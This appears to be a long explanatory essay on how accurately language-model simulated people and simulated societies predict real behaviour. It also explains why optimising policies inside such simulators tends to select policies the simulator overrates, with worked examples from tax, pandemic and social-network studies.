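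A simulation can use a language model to make people's choices and conventional code to work out the financial results. In an example from *S²-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a household earns 6,000 yuan a month and has 3,000 in cash. The model chooses whether to put off a 20,000-yuan purchase or borrow half or all of the price over two years. If it borrows the full price, the repayments are more than 830 yuan a month, but the household has only 700 left after its usual spending, so its savings gradually shrink. The code does this arithmetic reliably, so the simulation's realism depends mostly on whether the model chooses as a real household would.

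The designer also has to decide how to turn the model's probabilities into choices. Suppose the model gives each of 100 similar people a 60 percent chance of supporting a tax. If the program draws each answer at random with those odds, about 60 will support the tax, but if it always picks the most likely answer, all 100 will.

### Can a model imitate a particular person?

In 2024, Park and colleagues built agents to simulate more than 1,000 Americans, using transcripts of two-hour interviews with them. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the agents' relative accuracy was 85 percent. People change some of their answers when they take the same survey twice, so the researchers divided the share of a person's answers that the agent matched by the share that the person repeated. For example, if people repeat 80 percent of their answers and the agents match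 68 percent, the relative accuracy is 68/80, or 85 percent.

This result was encouraging, but Peng and colleagues point out that the data aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. If somebody talks about their politics in an interview, a model can predict their answers about politics without knowing much else about them.

Peng and colleagues therefore ran 19 new studies in which 1,784 people and their twins, built from a public dataset, answered the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring by algorithm and willingness to share misinformation. The table shows how well the twins did when the model, GPT-4.1, had different amounts of information. An accuracy of 1 would be a perfect match, and being one point off on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The correlation measures how well the twins' answers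 track differences between people.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with answers chosen at random | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, with answers from the model | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Nearly all of the accuracy came from the model's general predictions of how people answer. The full record added almost no accuracy beyond what the demographic facts provided. Relative accuracy can also make a model look better than it is. In an earlier test, twins built from the same dataset had an accuracy of 72 percent and a relative accuracy of 88 percent, which implies that people reproduced their own earlier answers with about 82 percent accuracy. If people were equally consistent in the new studies, the full twins' relative accuracy would be 91 percent, but a model given no information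 about the person would score 90 percent and random answers would score 77 percent.

The full record did improve the correlation, which can rise even when the average error stays the same. Suppose one person rates a feeling at 2 out of 7 and another rates it at 4. If their twins answer 3 and 3, each is off by one point. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still off by one point, but they now rank the two people correctly. But a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between people. Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. An agent can score well on that measure by predicting which statements most people agree with.

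Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the dataset, but the best correlation, 0.23, came from the original model with its randomness turned off. The correlations may be low because people are hard to predict. A conventional statistical model given the same personal records needed about 180 people's answers to each new question to match the twins' correlation, and even with 650 its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins did as well without any of those answers, which is a real achievement, but their correlation is still too low to justify treating a twin as a copy of a person.

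### Do the errors cancel out in a group?

Planners usually need to know what a group thinks, rather than any one person. Random errors in the twins' answers would largely cancel out in the average of a large group, but the twins' average differed significantly from the human average for 105 of the 164 outcomes. The typical gap was about a third of the standard deviation of people's answers. Peng and colleagues estimate that the twins' average is about as accurate as a survey of ten people. Their calculation squares the average error, which understates the effect of large errors. Comparing average errors directly lowers the estimate to about five people.

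Many of the errors are systematic. The twins were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people can be trusted, to accept hiring by algorithm and to support paying more tax for healthcare. When questions had correct answers, the twins tended to get them all right. A planner testing a complicated tax credit on simulated people could therefore badly overestimate how many real people would understand the rules and claim the money.

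The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested whether digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The twins also exaggerated the differences between groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

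These last two faults can both arise when a model always gives the most likely answer for each group. Suppose 60 of 100 Democrats and 40 of 100 Republicans support a tax. In the simulation, all the Democrats will support it and all the Republicans will oppose it. Overall support is still 50 percent, but the gap between the parties grows from 20 points to 100, and each party is unanimous.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys of Americans and Canadians, and found that the models exaggerated the differences between groups on some topics and shrank them on others. They were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Overall, the models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. This is a demanding comparison, since a planner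 who relies on simulated people wouldn't have the real average, but it shows that asking these models to answer for particular groups can be less accurate than ignoring the differences between groups.

Simulating individuals may even make the overall result less accurate. Prolific, an online survey platform, surveyed 996 Americans and then tried to reproduce their answers with a model. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that giving the model demographic personas tripled the error compared with asking it directly how the whole population would answer.

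Adding more simulated people doesn't help much either. In Morris, Leff and Enns's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, increasing the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 cut the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. The agents came within about two points of a real poll on the president's approval rating, but were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The study appeared on the website of Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, and Prolific and Pew also have reasons to prefer human respondents, but their results agree with those of the academic studies. These results are discouraging for policy, because few pollsters will have asked about a new proposal.

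### Have the models already read the answers?

Planners care more about effects than about opinions, so experiments are a more relevant test than surveys. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had a language model predict the results of many social experiments. Peng and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models can get the direction of an effect right, but they also cite a large replication study by Cui, Li and Zhou, which found that models overestimate the size of effects. A planner who relied on an exaggerated estimate might pay for a policy that wasn't worth its cost.

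The models' training data may also have included descriptions of the experiments. Peng and colleagues found signs of this when they tested the default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option. The twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known experiment but failed to reproduce it in a newly designed one. However, in an earlier test, the same kind of twin reproduced only about half of the effects found in people, even though most of those experiments were also well known.

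Some of the experiments Hewitt and colleagues collected were unpublished when the model was trained. The predictions were accurate for those too, so leakage can't explain all of the models' success. But unpublished experiments often resemble published ones, so this accuracy may not extend to new policies that are unlike anything in the literature.

Elections are another test that a model can't have memorised. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated voters with the results of 14 races. The simulated polls missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, which is worse than the 6.4 points for averages of real polls from the same day, but not hopeless. However, American elections are among the most heavily polled events in the world, so a model may have been trained on a great deal of data about how each state usually votes.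 No such data would exist for an untried policy.

Planners could also ask people who know the subject. Peng and colleagues had 68 respondents, mostly scholars and managers, predict the results of five of their experiments. In all five, the true effect on people fell within the 95 percent interval of these predictions. Five experiments are too few to show that experts beat simulations, but anyone proposing a simulation should compare it with this much simpler method.

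### How do researchers check a simulated society?

In a simulated society, agents also react to one another, so their individual errors can grow or cancel out. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies of this kind and found five ways of validating them:

| Comparison | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human or AI judgement | Asking people whether a conversation looks real | A convincing conversation can come from an unrealistic society |
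| Well-known social patterns | Checking whether like-minded agents form clusters | The model may have read about the pattern |
| Similar models | Comparing results with an older simulation | Both may be wrong |
| Data from people | Comparing simulated posts with real ones | The data may have little to do with the study's question |
| Internal consistency | Changing the settings and running it again | Stable results can still be wrong |

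Larooij and Törnberg conclude that many studies rely on whether the behaviour looks plausible, or on measures only loosely related to the mechanism being studied. For example, some researchers built an artificial version of Reddit and asked people to pick out the simulated conversations. This is a reasonable test of whether a simulation writes like real people, but it provides little evidence about whether a new moderation rule would make people behave better.

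The military has the same problem with combat models that look right to experts. Language models may make this problem worse because they are very good at producing human-sounding text. Older agent-based models were often unrealistic, but researchers could at least read the rules their agents followed. When an agent run by a language model stays at home during a simulated epidemic, it is very hard to find out why. The agent may be weighing the risk as a person would, or repeating descriptions of epidemics from its training data.

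Larooij and Törnberg propose a minimum standard for testing a simulation. The test should address the outcome or mechanism that the simulation is meant to inform, use data from people, and produce a result that holds up over several runs. This standard seems hard to object to. However, one person classified all 35 studies, and another reader might have judged some of them differently.

### Small changes to the set-up

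Ye and colleagues want researchers to go further and test whether their conclusions survive small changes in the design. The 76-point gap in their prisoner's dilemma experiment came from GPT-5.2, whose players cooperated less when both personas were written as bullet lists instead of ordinary prose. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a similar gap, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of about 36 points, and DeepSeek V3.2 hardly changed. Describing the game in moral terms made the players more cooperative, but changing the layout of their memory made little difference. It would have been hard to predict which of these changes mattered.

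In a second experiment, 100 agents with fixed opinions about regulating AI posted messages on a simulated social network. In the first version of the network, 46 percent of the interaction was between agents on the same side. When the researchers connected like-minded agents slightly more often at the start, this rose to 54 percent, a majority. Someone who tested only one network could therefore have concluded that an echo chamber forms or that it doesn't, depending on which network they used.

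Real social networks differ, so it is useful to learn that echo chambers form in some and not others. But describing real people in a bullet list doesn't make them cooperate less, so that result shows a fault in the simulation. Ye and colleagues ask researchers to say in advance which changes should affect the result, and to limit their claims if any others do.

Simulations used only to suggest ideas would need just modest checks. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that every scientific method is sensitive to its design, but point out that other fields have developed standard ways to deal with this. Nobody can test every combination of model, wording and network, but a planner could limit the work by checking only whether the ranking of the policies changes. If policy A beats policy B when the personas are written in prose but loses when they are written as bullet lists, the planner can't use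 the simulation to choose between them.

Passing such checks is not enough. *Consistently Wrong*, a 2026 post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, describes a study in which Jahn and colleagues repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three successive weeks, using both people and language models. The simulated samples became surprisingly good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at reproducing the human ones.

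### Half a billion households

In the University of Hong Kong simulation, Li, Wang and colleagues used survey data to construct 500 million synthetic households and ran 12 million of them through the loan decision described earlier. Each household chose twice, once with the purchase price and credit limit both set at 20,000 yuan and once with both at 30,000. A small language model called YN-mini, trained on 2.9 million examples drawn from real financial surveys, made all 24 million choices in a run that took about four hours.

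In the simulation, the higher price and limit raised average spending over the year by 2,887 yuan and the share of households that defaulted by 1.7 percentage points. A government deciding how tightly to regulate consumer credit would find these figures very useful if they were accurate.

Several of the paper's own tests give reasons for caution. On survey questions kept out of its training, YN-mini predicted 74.6 percent of answers correctly. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have scored 71.8 percent, and none of the 13 other models in the full comparison scored that high. Accuracy is a slightly unfair measure, because always guessing the common answer scores well without identifying anyone who answers differently. On a measure that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones, YN-mini scored 38.4 percent and the guessing strategy scored 32.2 percent. Several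 of the other models also beat the guessing strategy on this measure. These models therefore have some ability to predict who will give unusual answers, but not much.

The lack of variety is easiest to see among older people. All 2,364,307 simulated households whose main decision maker was 65 or older put off the purchase under both conditions. In reality, some of them would surely have bought something. The program may have always chosen the most probable option, as it did in another of the paper's experiments. If so, even a 40 percent chance of borrowing would have produced no borrowers. Li, Wang and colleagues advise comparing this result with real demand before using it in forecasts.

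The language of the prompt also mattered. In a smaller set of cases, raising the price and credit limit by half increased average spending by 17,148 yuan when the prompt was in English, but by only 1,194 yuan when it was in Chinese. The households and their finances were the same in both languages. The run with 12 million households used English.

The most worrying result for a planner comes from Li, Wang and colleagues, who simulated how 1,060 Chinese households responded to a tax cut in October 2018 and compared the predicted spending for the year with what the households actually spent. The table also shows how much each method predicted the tax cut would change spending from September to December, a period over which it was worth 221 yuan per household.

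| Method | Average error in yearly spending (yuan) | Predicted effect of the tax cut (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Assume spending stays the same | 52,421 | – |
| Calculate the rational choice | 53,128 | +250 |
| YN-Lite-4B, a mid-sized model | 53,990 | +503 |
| YN-master-9B, the largest model | 51,312 | −904 |
| YN-mini, the smallest model | 72,430 | −2,006 |

The largest model predicted spending best, though only 2 percent better than assuming no change. But it also predicted that households given 221 yuan of extra income would spend 904 yuan less. The test doesn't measure the true effect, but such a response is very hard to believe. A planner who chose the simulator with the lowest error would conclude that tax cuts reduce spending, although the second most accurate of the three models predicted the opposite. YN-mini, which made the choices for the 12 million households, had the largest error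 and predicted the least plausible effect.

Average spending was about 99,000 yuan a year, so an error of a thousand yuan in the estimated effect hardly changes the accuracy of the total. Two-thirds of each forecast was also just the household's earlier spending, which inflated the forecasts' apparent accuracy.

### Why variety matters

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) says that language models tend to act as an "average persona". In a number-guessing game, for example, GPT-4 favoured the same popular numbers as people but chose the others much less often. The answers of Peng's digital twins also varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulations. Researchers had compared most of them with real data, but had checked whether the agents varied as much as people in fewer than half. Most of the simulations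 they checked had too little variety.

This can ruin a simulation even if the average is exactly right. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described people who join in once enough others have. Suppose ten neighbours are deciding whether to leave before a flood. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must leave first. Someone with a threshold of zero leaves without waiting for anyone.

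| Street | Thresholds | Average | Standard deviation | How many leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 10 |
| Simulated, with little variety | 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Simulated, with nearly the right variety | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1 |

On the real street, the first person leaves, which persuades the next to leave, and so on until the street is empty. On the second street, everyone waits for somebody else to leave first. A survey of average attitudes would show no difference between the two streets.

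The estimated effect of a policy is wrong too. If officials persuaded any four people on the second street to leave, the other six would follow. A planner using that simulation would credit the officials with saving ten people, but on the real street all ten would have left anyway.

The third street shows why matching the standard deviation is not enough. The spread of its thresholds is almost right, but nobody has a threshold of one, so the first person leaves and nobody follows. A modeller could add random variation to the agents until their answers were as spread out as those in a survey and still leave out the few people who determine the outcome.

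The results of larger simulations also depend on how varied the agents are. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations of 100-agent societies and controlled how much the agents' personalities differed. Agents in the varied societies held a wider range of opinions but were less divided into separate camps. The uniform societies turned into echo chambers in which nearly everyone agreed. This suggests that a planner studying polarisation could get the wrong answer just because the simulated agents were too similar. It doesn't show that real societies work the same way, because all the agents were simulated.

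Some questions need less variety. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1971 that neighbourhoods can become segregated even if everyone has the same mild preference about their neighbours, and later researchers reproduced this with language-model agents. Wu and colleagues also accept that variety matters less when a study is about typical behaviour. It matters most when a few unusual people can start something that others copy, such as a bank run, a riot or a rumour.

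### Using simulated people alongside real ones

Most defenders of these simulations don't claim they can replace people. Wu and colleagues think the simulations are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses and explanations, and would limit conclusions to broad patterns when the agents vary too little. Prolific's researchers likewise recommend simulated respondents for exploratory work. Peng and colleagues suggest treating digital twins as well-informed advisers instead of copies of particular people.

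This is a good case for tools such as Singapore's Echo, where an official reads the simulated objections and then asks real people. Even an unrepresentative objection can be useful there, because somebody can check it. The case is much weaker for an AI planner that acts directly on simulated results without that check.

A more ambitious proposal is to combine many simulated answers with a small human sample. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) treats this as a question about statistics: how lifelike the twins seem matters less than how many human answers they can save. In a simple version, a researcher surveys a few people, has their twins answer the same question, and then has a much larger number of other people's twins answer it too. The estimate is

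H + λ(T − t),

where H is the average answer of the people surveyed, t is the average answer of their own twins, and T is the average answer of the larger group of twins. The number λ sets how much weight the twins get. If the twins are all ten points too optimistic, T and t are both ten points too high, so the error cancels out.

This removes the twins' average bias, but it saves few interviews unless the twins' answers predict how people's answers differ. With the best λ and a very large number of twins, the variance of the estimate is 1 − r² times the variance from the human sample alone, where r is the correlation between people's answers and their twins'. The table shows the effect for a survey of 1,000 people.

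| Correlation between people and twins | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|
| 0.20, the average in Peng's studies | about 1,040 |
| 0.56, for a question about feeling a lack of control | about 1,450 |
| 0.90, a hypothetical much better twin | about 5,300 |

With today's average twin, an unlimited number of simulated people improves the estimate about as much as 40 extra interviews would. Giving the twins too much weight can make the estimate less precise than the human sample alone. But the method is safe if the researcher chooses this weight, λ, well, and its benefits would grow quickly if twins improved.

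The same method could correct the estimated effect of a policy on people's answers, if the researcher randomly split the human sample in two and showed each half a different version of the policy. It can't correct a simulation of what happens once people influence one another, because a sample of separate individuals doesn't contain those interactions. For that, the planner would need a sample of whole communities, such as towns that try the policy first.

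## Why does searching for the best policy bring out a simulator's errors?

A policy can score highly in a simulation because it is good or because the simulator overrates it. A planner that picks the highest score can't tell these apart, and the more policies it compares, the more likely it is to find one that the simulator badly overrates.

### The winner is usually overrated

Suppose a planner uses a simulator to score 100 equally good policies, and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The simulator is right on average, but the policy with the highest score is the one with the largest error in its favour. That error averages about 2.5 with 100 policies and about 3.9 with 10,000. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006.

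If some policies really are better than others, searching also does some good. The last two columns of the table assume that the policies' true values vary as much as the errors do, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Policies compared | Error of the winner, if all are equally good | Score of the winner, if they differ | True value of that winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
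| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

In this case, half of the winning policy's score is real and the other half is simulator error. A longer search finds a better policy, but it also widens the gap between the score the simulator predicts and the result the planner gets.

A longer search can even lead the planner to choose a worse policy if the simulator is less accurate about some policies than others. Suppose that 100 familiar policies have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, while 100 novel ones have errors with a standard deviation of 3. The true values vary as before in both groups. On average, the best-scoring familiar policy scores 2.8 and is worth 2.2. The best-scoring novel policy scores 7.9 but is worth only 0.8. The planner will almost always choose the novel one, so it would have done better if nobody had proposed any novel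 policies.

Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each score towards the average before comparing the scores, and shrinking unreliable ones more. Here the planner would multiply each score by the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores. That fraction is 0.8 for familiar policies and 0.1 for novel ones, so the planner would choose a familiar policy. To do this, the planner needs to know roughly how large the errors are, which is hardest for policies that nobody has tried.

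Some errors are less dangerous. If the simulator overrates every policy by the same amount, the ranking is still right. Similar policies tend to share errors, so comparing 10,000 variants of one tax schedule may be no riskier than comparing a few dozen unrelated policies. If the winner's score came partly from lucky random numbers, rerunning the simulation with new random numbers will reveal that, but it won't reveal an error in the equations.

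### How small errors add up

Most policies play out over many steps, and an error at one step changes the starting point for the next. The simulation lemma, a version of which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, sets an upper limit on how far these errors can add up.

Let ε be the most by which the simulator misstates the probability of any event at the next step. If ε is 0.01, we can pair simulated histories with real ones so that at most 1 percent of the pairs that still match come apart at each step. After t steps, at most t percent have come apart. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, a pair that has come apart can differ by at most 1 per step. The average error over 50 steps is therefore at most

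0.01 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) = 12.25,

or about 12 out of a possible 50. For H steps, the limit is εH(H − 1)/2, so doubling the number of steps to 100 roughly quadruples it, to about 50 out of 100.

The lemma requires that the simulation and reality start in the same state and follow the same policy, that the simulator calculates rewards correctly, and that the state includes everything that affects what happens next. The last condition is hard to meet for a society, where people's reactions may depend on events from years ago.

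The limit is also a worst case. The real error may be far below it, because errors can cancel out and some systems return to normal after a disturbance. ε is also a very strict measure. If a model without randomness predicts 1,001 infections and there are 1,000, it gave the true outcome a probability of zero, so ε is 1 and the lemma gives no useful limit. Other versions measure the distance between the predicted state and the real one. They also assume that a small difference in the state changes later rewards only slightly, which may fail when hospitals are nearly full.

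*Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) proves a version for tasks with a single score at the end. Its limit is the highest possible score times the sum of the one-step errors, which in this example is 25 out of 50. The limit is higher because a pair that diverges at any step can lose the whole score. The proof doesn't need a complete description of the state, because it lets each step depend on the entire history. It also doesn't assume that the simulator is equally accurate everywhere, because it weights each error by how often the policy reaches the situation where the error occurs.

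### Errors matter where the policy leads

Suppose a simulator is always wrong in situations that make up 0.1 percent of past data and always right otherwise. It would be 99.9 percent accurate when tested on past data. If those situations arise 20 percent of the time under a new policy, the simulator's predictions for that policy will be wrong 20 percent of the time.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) describes how searching for the best policy leads to simulator exploitation, in which an optimiser finds policies that score well only because of the simulator's errors. The danger is greatest with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. If an unrealistic action earns a high reward, the program can learn to repeat it.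 This doesn't happen in Go, because the simulator is the rules of the game. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) concludes that the successes of reinforcement learning depend on having an accurate simulator, so its success in Go is a poor guide to how well it would work for tax policy.

In one example, Ahmed and Khalil had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, manage two people in Cairo by chat for five shifts, with 7,000 Egyptian pounds to make as many USB desk lamps as possible. The workers made two. Ahmed and Khalil then built a simulation of the task, in which another language model played the workers, the shops and the rest of the city. In an early version, an AI manager reached the target of five lamps by having light strips taped inside cardboard tubes. The manager had never tested this design, but it worked every time. The simulation made success too easy, so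 the manager could benefit from this error without looking for a loophole.

Ahmed and Khalil responded by making setbacks as common as they had been in Cairo and by fixing many facts about the city in advance. Audits can detect contradictions between the simulator's output and those facts, but none of their checks measures its errors about things nobody observed, such as the stock of a shop the workers never visited. In the final trials, between a quarter and a third of the log entries that named a business named at least one that nobody had dealt with in reality.

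Collecting more data doesn't necessarily fix the problem. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that always orders the same amount and sells out. Its records show that customers wanted at least that much, but not whether a larger order would also have sold. The owner could update a simulator with these records every day and never correct an error about larger orders. A government that has never taxed income above 50 percent has the same problem with higher rates.

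### An AI that sets taxes

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to optimise policy in a simulated society. It puts four or ten simulated people in a small two-dimensional world where they collect and trade wood and stone, and build houses for money. Each person's score rises with money, though by less the more they have, and falls with work. A simulated government sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years and shares the revenue equally among the people.

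Both the people and the government use reinforcement learning, an arrangement called two-level learning. The people learn to do their best under the current taxes, while the government learns which taxes maximise social welfare once people have adapted. The learning is unstable because every change in the taxes changes what the people should do. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the people first, phased in the burden of work and taxes gradually, and exposed them to random tax rates before the government began to optimise.

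Zheng and colleagues mainly compared the AI's taxes with those from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of income and how strongly people's income responds to taxes. In the version with four people, the product of equality and productivity was 12 percent higher under the AI's taxes than under Saez's, and a different measure of welfare, which gives more weight to the poor, was 8 percent higher. With ten people, the gains were 8.6 and 2 percent. The comparison was fair within the simulation, since they tried many values for the response to taxes and used the one that worked best for the formula.

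Saez's formula does worse in the simulation because it assumes that people's responses to taxes don't affect one another. When the most skilled builder is taxed more, that builder buys less wood and stone, so the poorer people who collect them earn less. The AI planner could learn to allow for this.

It set the highest rates on middle incomes, with lower rates just below and above them. The simulated people learned to exploit this by earning a lot in some years and little in others. Suppose the tax is 60 percent on income between 39 and 160 coins and 10 percent on the rest. Someone who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 153 coins in total, but earning 320 in one year and nothing in the next reduces the total to 92.5. Under a version of the American system, in which rates rise with income, bunching income would usually raise the bill, and the simulated people didn't do it.

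The method tests taxes on simulated people who try to avoid them, which is a strength, but they can do so only in ways the simulation allows. Real taxpayers can hide income, set up companies or move abroad. An optimiser could set a very high rate on top incomes just because nobody in the simulation can leave.

Zheng and colleagues are only partly right to say that their method does not suffer from the Lucas critique. They say this because the simulated people change their behaviour when taxes change, but those people's goals and options are assumptions. If the assumptions are wrong, the responses to a new tax will be wrong as well.

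Outside the simulated world, Zheng and colleagues checked the AI's taxes only against theory. In a much simpler economy, where 100 people each make one decision about how much to work, the AI found nearly the same taxes as Saez's formula, which gives the best possible answer there. This shows that the search works when the right answer is known, but it doesn't show whether the larger simulation resembles a real economy. Zheng and colleagues used no real data and say the results are not ready for real policy.

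### Language models as lawmakers

A later experiment casts doubt on how much the AI Economist had learned about responding to events. Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legislative Models*, replaced everything the simulated government could observe about the economy with fixed values. Performance didn't change, so a fixed tax schedule would apparently have done just as well. A real government would need to respond to recessions and other surprises, but the simulated one could perform as well without learning how.

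Gasztowtt and colleagues then tried a simpler method. They described the problem to a language model, asked it to suggest taxes or incentives, told it the results and asked again. They tested this in three small games. In the first, seven players collect apples, which stop growing back if the players pick too many. In the second, somebody has to clean a polluted river or the apples stop growing. In the third, some players have to pull a lever so that others can leave through a door.

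In the first game, GPT-4o mini did about as well as the AI Economist and settled on a policy after about 36,000 time steps, compared with 984,000. In the river game, the language models were again much faster, but their final policies were worse. The AI Economist paid players about 2.75 for cleaning, while Gemini 1.5 Flash typically stopped at about 2. The language models tended to avoid extreme incentives, particularly when the reason for them wasn't obvious.

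That caution lowered their scores in the game but might help in reality. Extreme policies often put people in situations where the simulator is least reliable, so avoiding such policies works a little like shrinking their scores. Nobody has tested this. Gasztowtt and colleagues didn't check any of the policies outside the three games, and they say real use is years away.

### Optimising the American response to COVID-19

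*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) describes a more realistic version of the AI Economist, which several of its developers built for the pandemic. An AI chooses how strict restrictions are in each of the 50 states and Washington, D.C., and how much the federal government pays each resident. Each state has its own compartmental epidemic model. Stricter rules reduce infections about four weeks later and tend to raise unemployment. Welfare is a weighted average of health, measured by deaths, and economic output.

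The researchers tested this simulator against real events. They fitted it to data up to November 2020 and used December's data to adjust some settings. They gave it the actual policies and compared its output with data up to April 2021. It explained 54 percent of the variation in unemployment and 35 percent of the variation in deaths. This is useful evidence about the simulator's forecasts, but it doesn't test the AI's policies, which nobody adopted.

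In the simulation, the AI's policies raised national welfare by 4.7 percent compared with the real ones, and 33 of the 51 state-level governments did better. The AI's restrictions were stricter at the start and ended sooner. Fewer people died, but average unemployment was higher.

Trott and colleagues also tested how the AI's policies would perform if the simulator was wrong about how strongly restrictions affect infections and unemployment. The policies still beat the real ones in most cases, but not when both effects were much stronger than assumed. This tests two uncertain numbers well, but it doesn't test structural errors, such as leaving out the spread of the virus between states or assuming that people never tire of restrictions.

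The federal payments show how an optimiser can recommend a policy because of what the model leaves out. The real government paid out $630 billion, while the AI paid only $35 billion on average, or 94 percent less. In the model, payments benefit the federal government mainly by making states more willing to impose restrictions. The measure of welfare doesn't include inequality or business failures, which payments might also have reduced. So the AI had little reason to pay people, and its choice is poor evidence that the real payments were too high. Quadrupling the weight the federal government gives to health relative to the economy raised the AI's payments to $4.4 trillion.

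The AI's policies also relaxed restrictions as the number of days since the start increased. This makes sense in the simulation, where vaccines always arrive on the same date and nothing after day 540 counts. A real government in March 2020 didn't know when vaccines would arrive. The researchers could spot this pattern because they had limited the AI to simple policies in which each input has a visible weight. It would be much harder to find in a large neural network. They suggest that a user might reduce or remove the weight on time.

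Trott and colleagues acknowledge that their AI learned from data for the whole of 2020, which nobody had when the pandemic began. They call the work a proof of concept and don't endorse using its policies.

### Optimising a social network

*PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) optimised the rules of a simulated social network. The simulated users are language-model agents trained on real posts and actions from Twitter (now X), and a second set of experiments uses Weibo, a Chinese platform. A learning program selects which posts to show to which users and adjusts its choices based on how they react.

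One goal was to get people with opposing opinions to interact without becoming abusive. In a simulated debate about anti-abortion legislation, the program raised the share of interactions between opponents from 4 to 56 percent, while the average toxicity score fell from 0.056 to 0.039. A second experiment limited how far different users' posts could spread, which reduced the share of users affected by misinformation from 40 to 24 percent.

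Huang and colleagues compared individual simulated users with real ones. The trained agents chose the same action as the real user, such as posting or sharing, 66 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the same language model without the training. Their check on the whole network was weaker, because they judged that average opinion moved as expected after major news events but did not compare it with measured public opinion. They scored the optimised rules only inside the simulation.

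Real users might react badly to seeing far more posts from opponents. A field experiment published in 2018 by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which Huang and colleagues cite, found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. Language-model agents may be more polite to opponents than people are. If so, the program could get a high score by arranging encounters that would go badly between real people.

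The results also include a side effect that was not part of the program's goal. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' average opinion moved from 0.01 to 0.38, towards support for the legislation. Either rules meant to encourage discussion would also sway people on abortion, or the simulation is wrong about that and there is less reason to believe its other results.

### Training a simulator against an adversary

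Researchers usually train a simulator to reduce its average error on past data. Older methods for preventing an optimiser from exploiting the simulator's errors keep that goal but make the optimiser more cautious, for example by penalising policies that depart from the data. This reduces the risk but also discourages the new ideas that make an AI planner attractive.

Dann and colleagues instead change the goal for the simulator. They look for the simulator whose largest gap between a policy's real value and its simulated value is as small as possible. The search is a game between two programs, in which one chooses policies with large gaps and the other improves the simulator.

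Finding the policy with the largest gap directly is hard, because the gap depends on everything that happens after the policy starts. Dann and colleagues prove that the largest gap is at most a constant times the largest total one-step error that any policy can accumulate in the real environment. A standard reinforcement-learning program can search for the policy that accumulates the most error if its reward is the simulator's one-step error. The program then visits the situations where the simulator is most wrong, collects data there and uses the data to retrain the simulator.

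The first tests of the method used five simulated control problems, such as moving a robot arm or making a one-legged robot hop. In the situations where small errors matter most, the ordinary simulator's error was between 1.55 and 2.2 times that of the new one. For a pendulum, the new simulator was worse on average but much better in the important situations, which is what the method is designed to do. However, the ordinary simulator learned only from a biased initial set of data, while the new one also received data from situations that were difficult for it, so some of the improvement must come from the extra data.

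A second test was fairer and more relevant to planning. Each method could collect data for a million steps. A new program then learned a policy using only the finished simulator. Policies learned with the new method came close to the best possible performance in all four tasks, but those learned with the ordinary method, which collected data while trying to earn rewards, failed in three.

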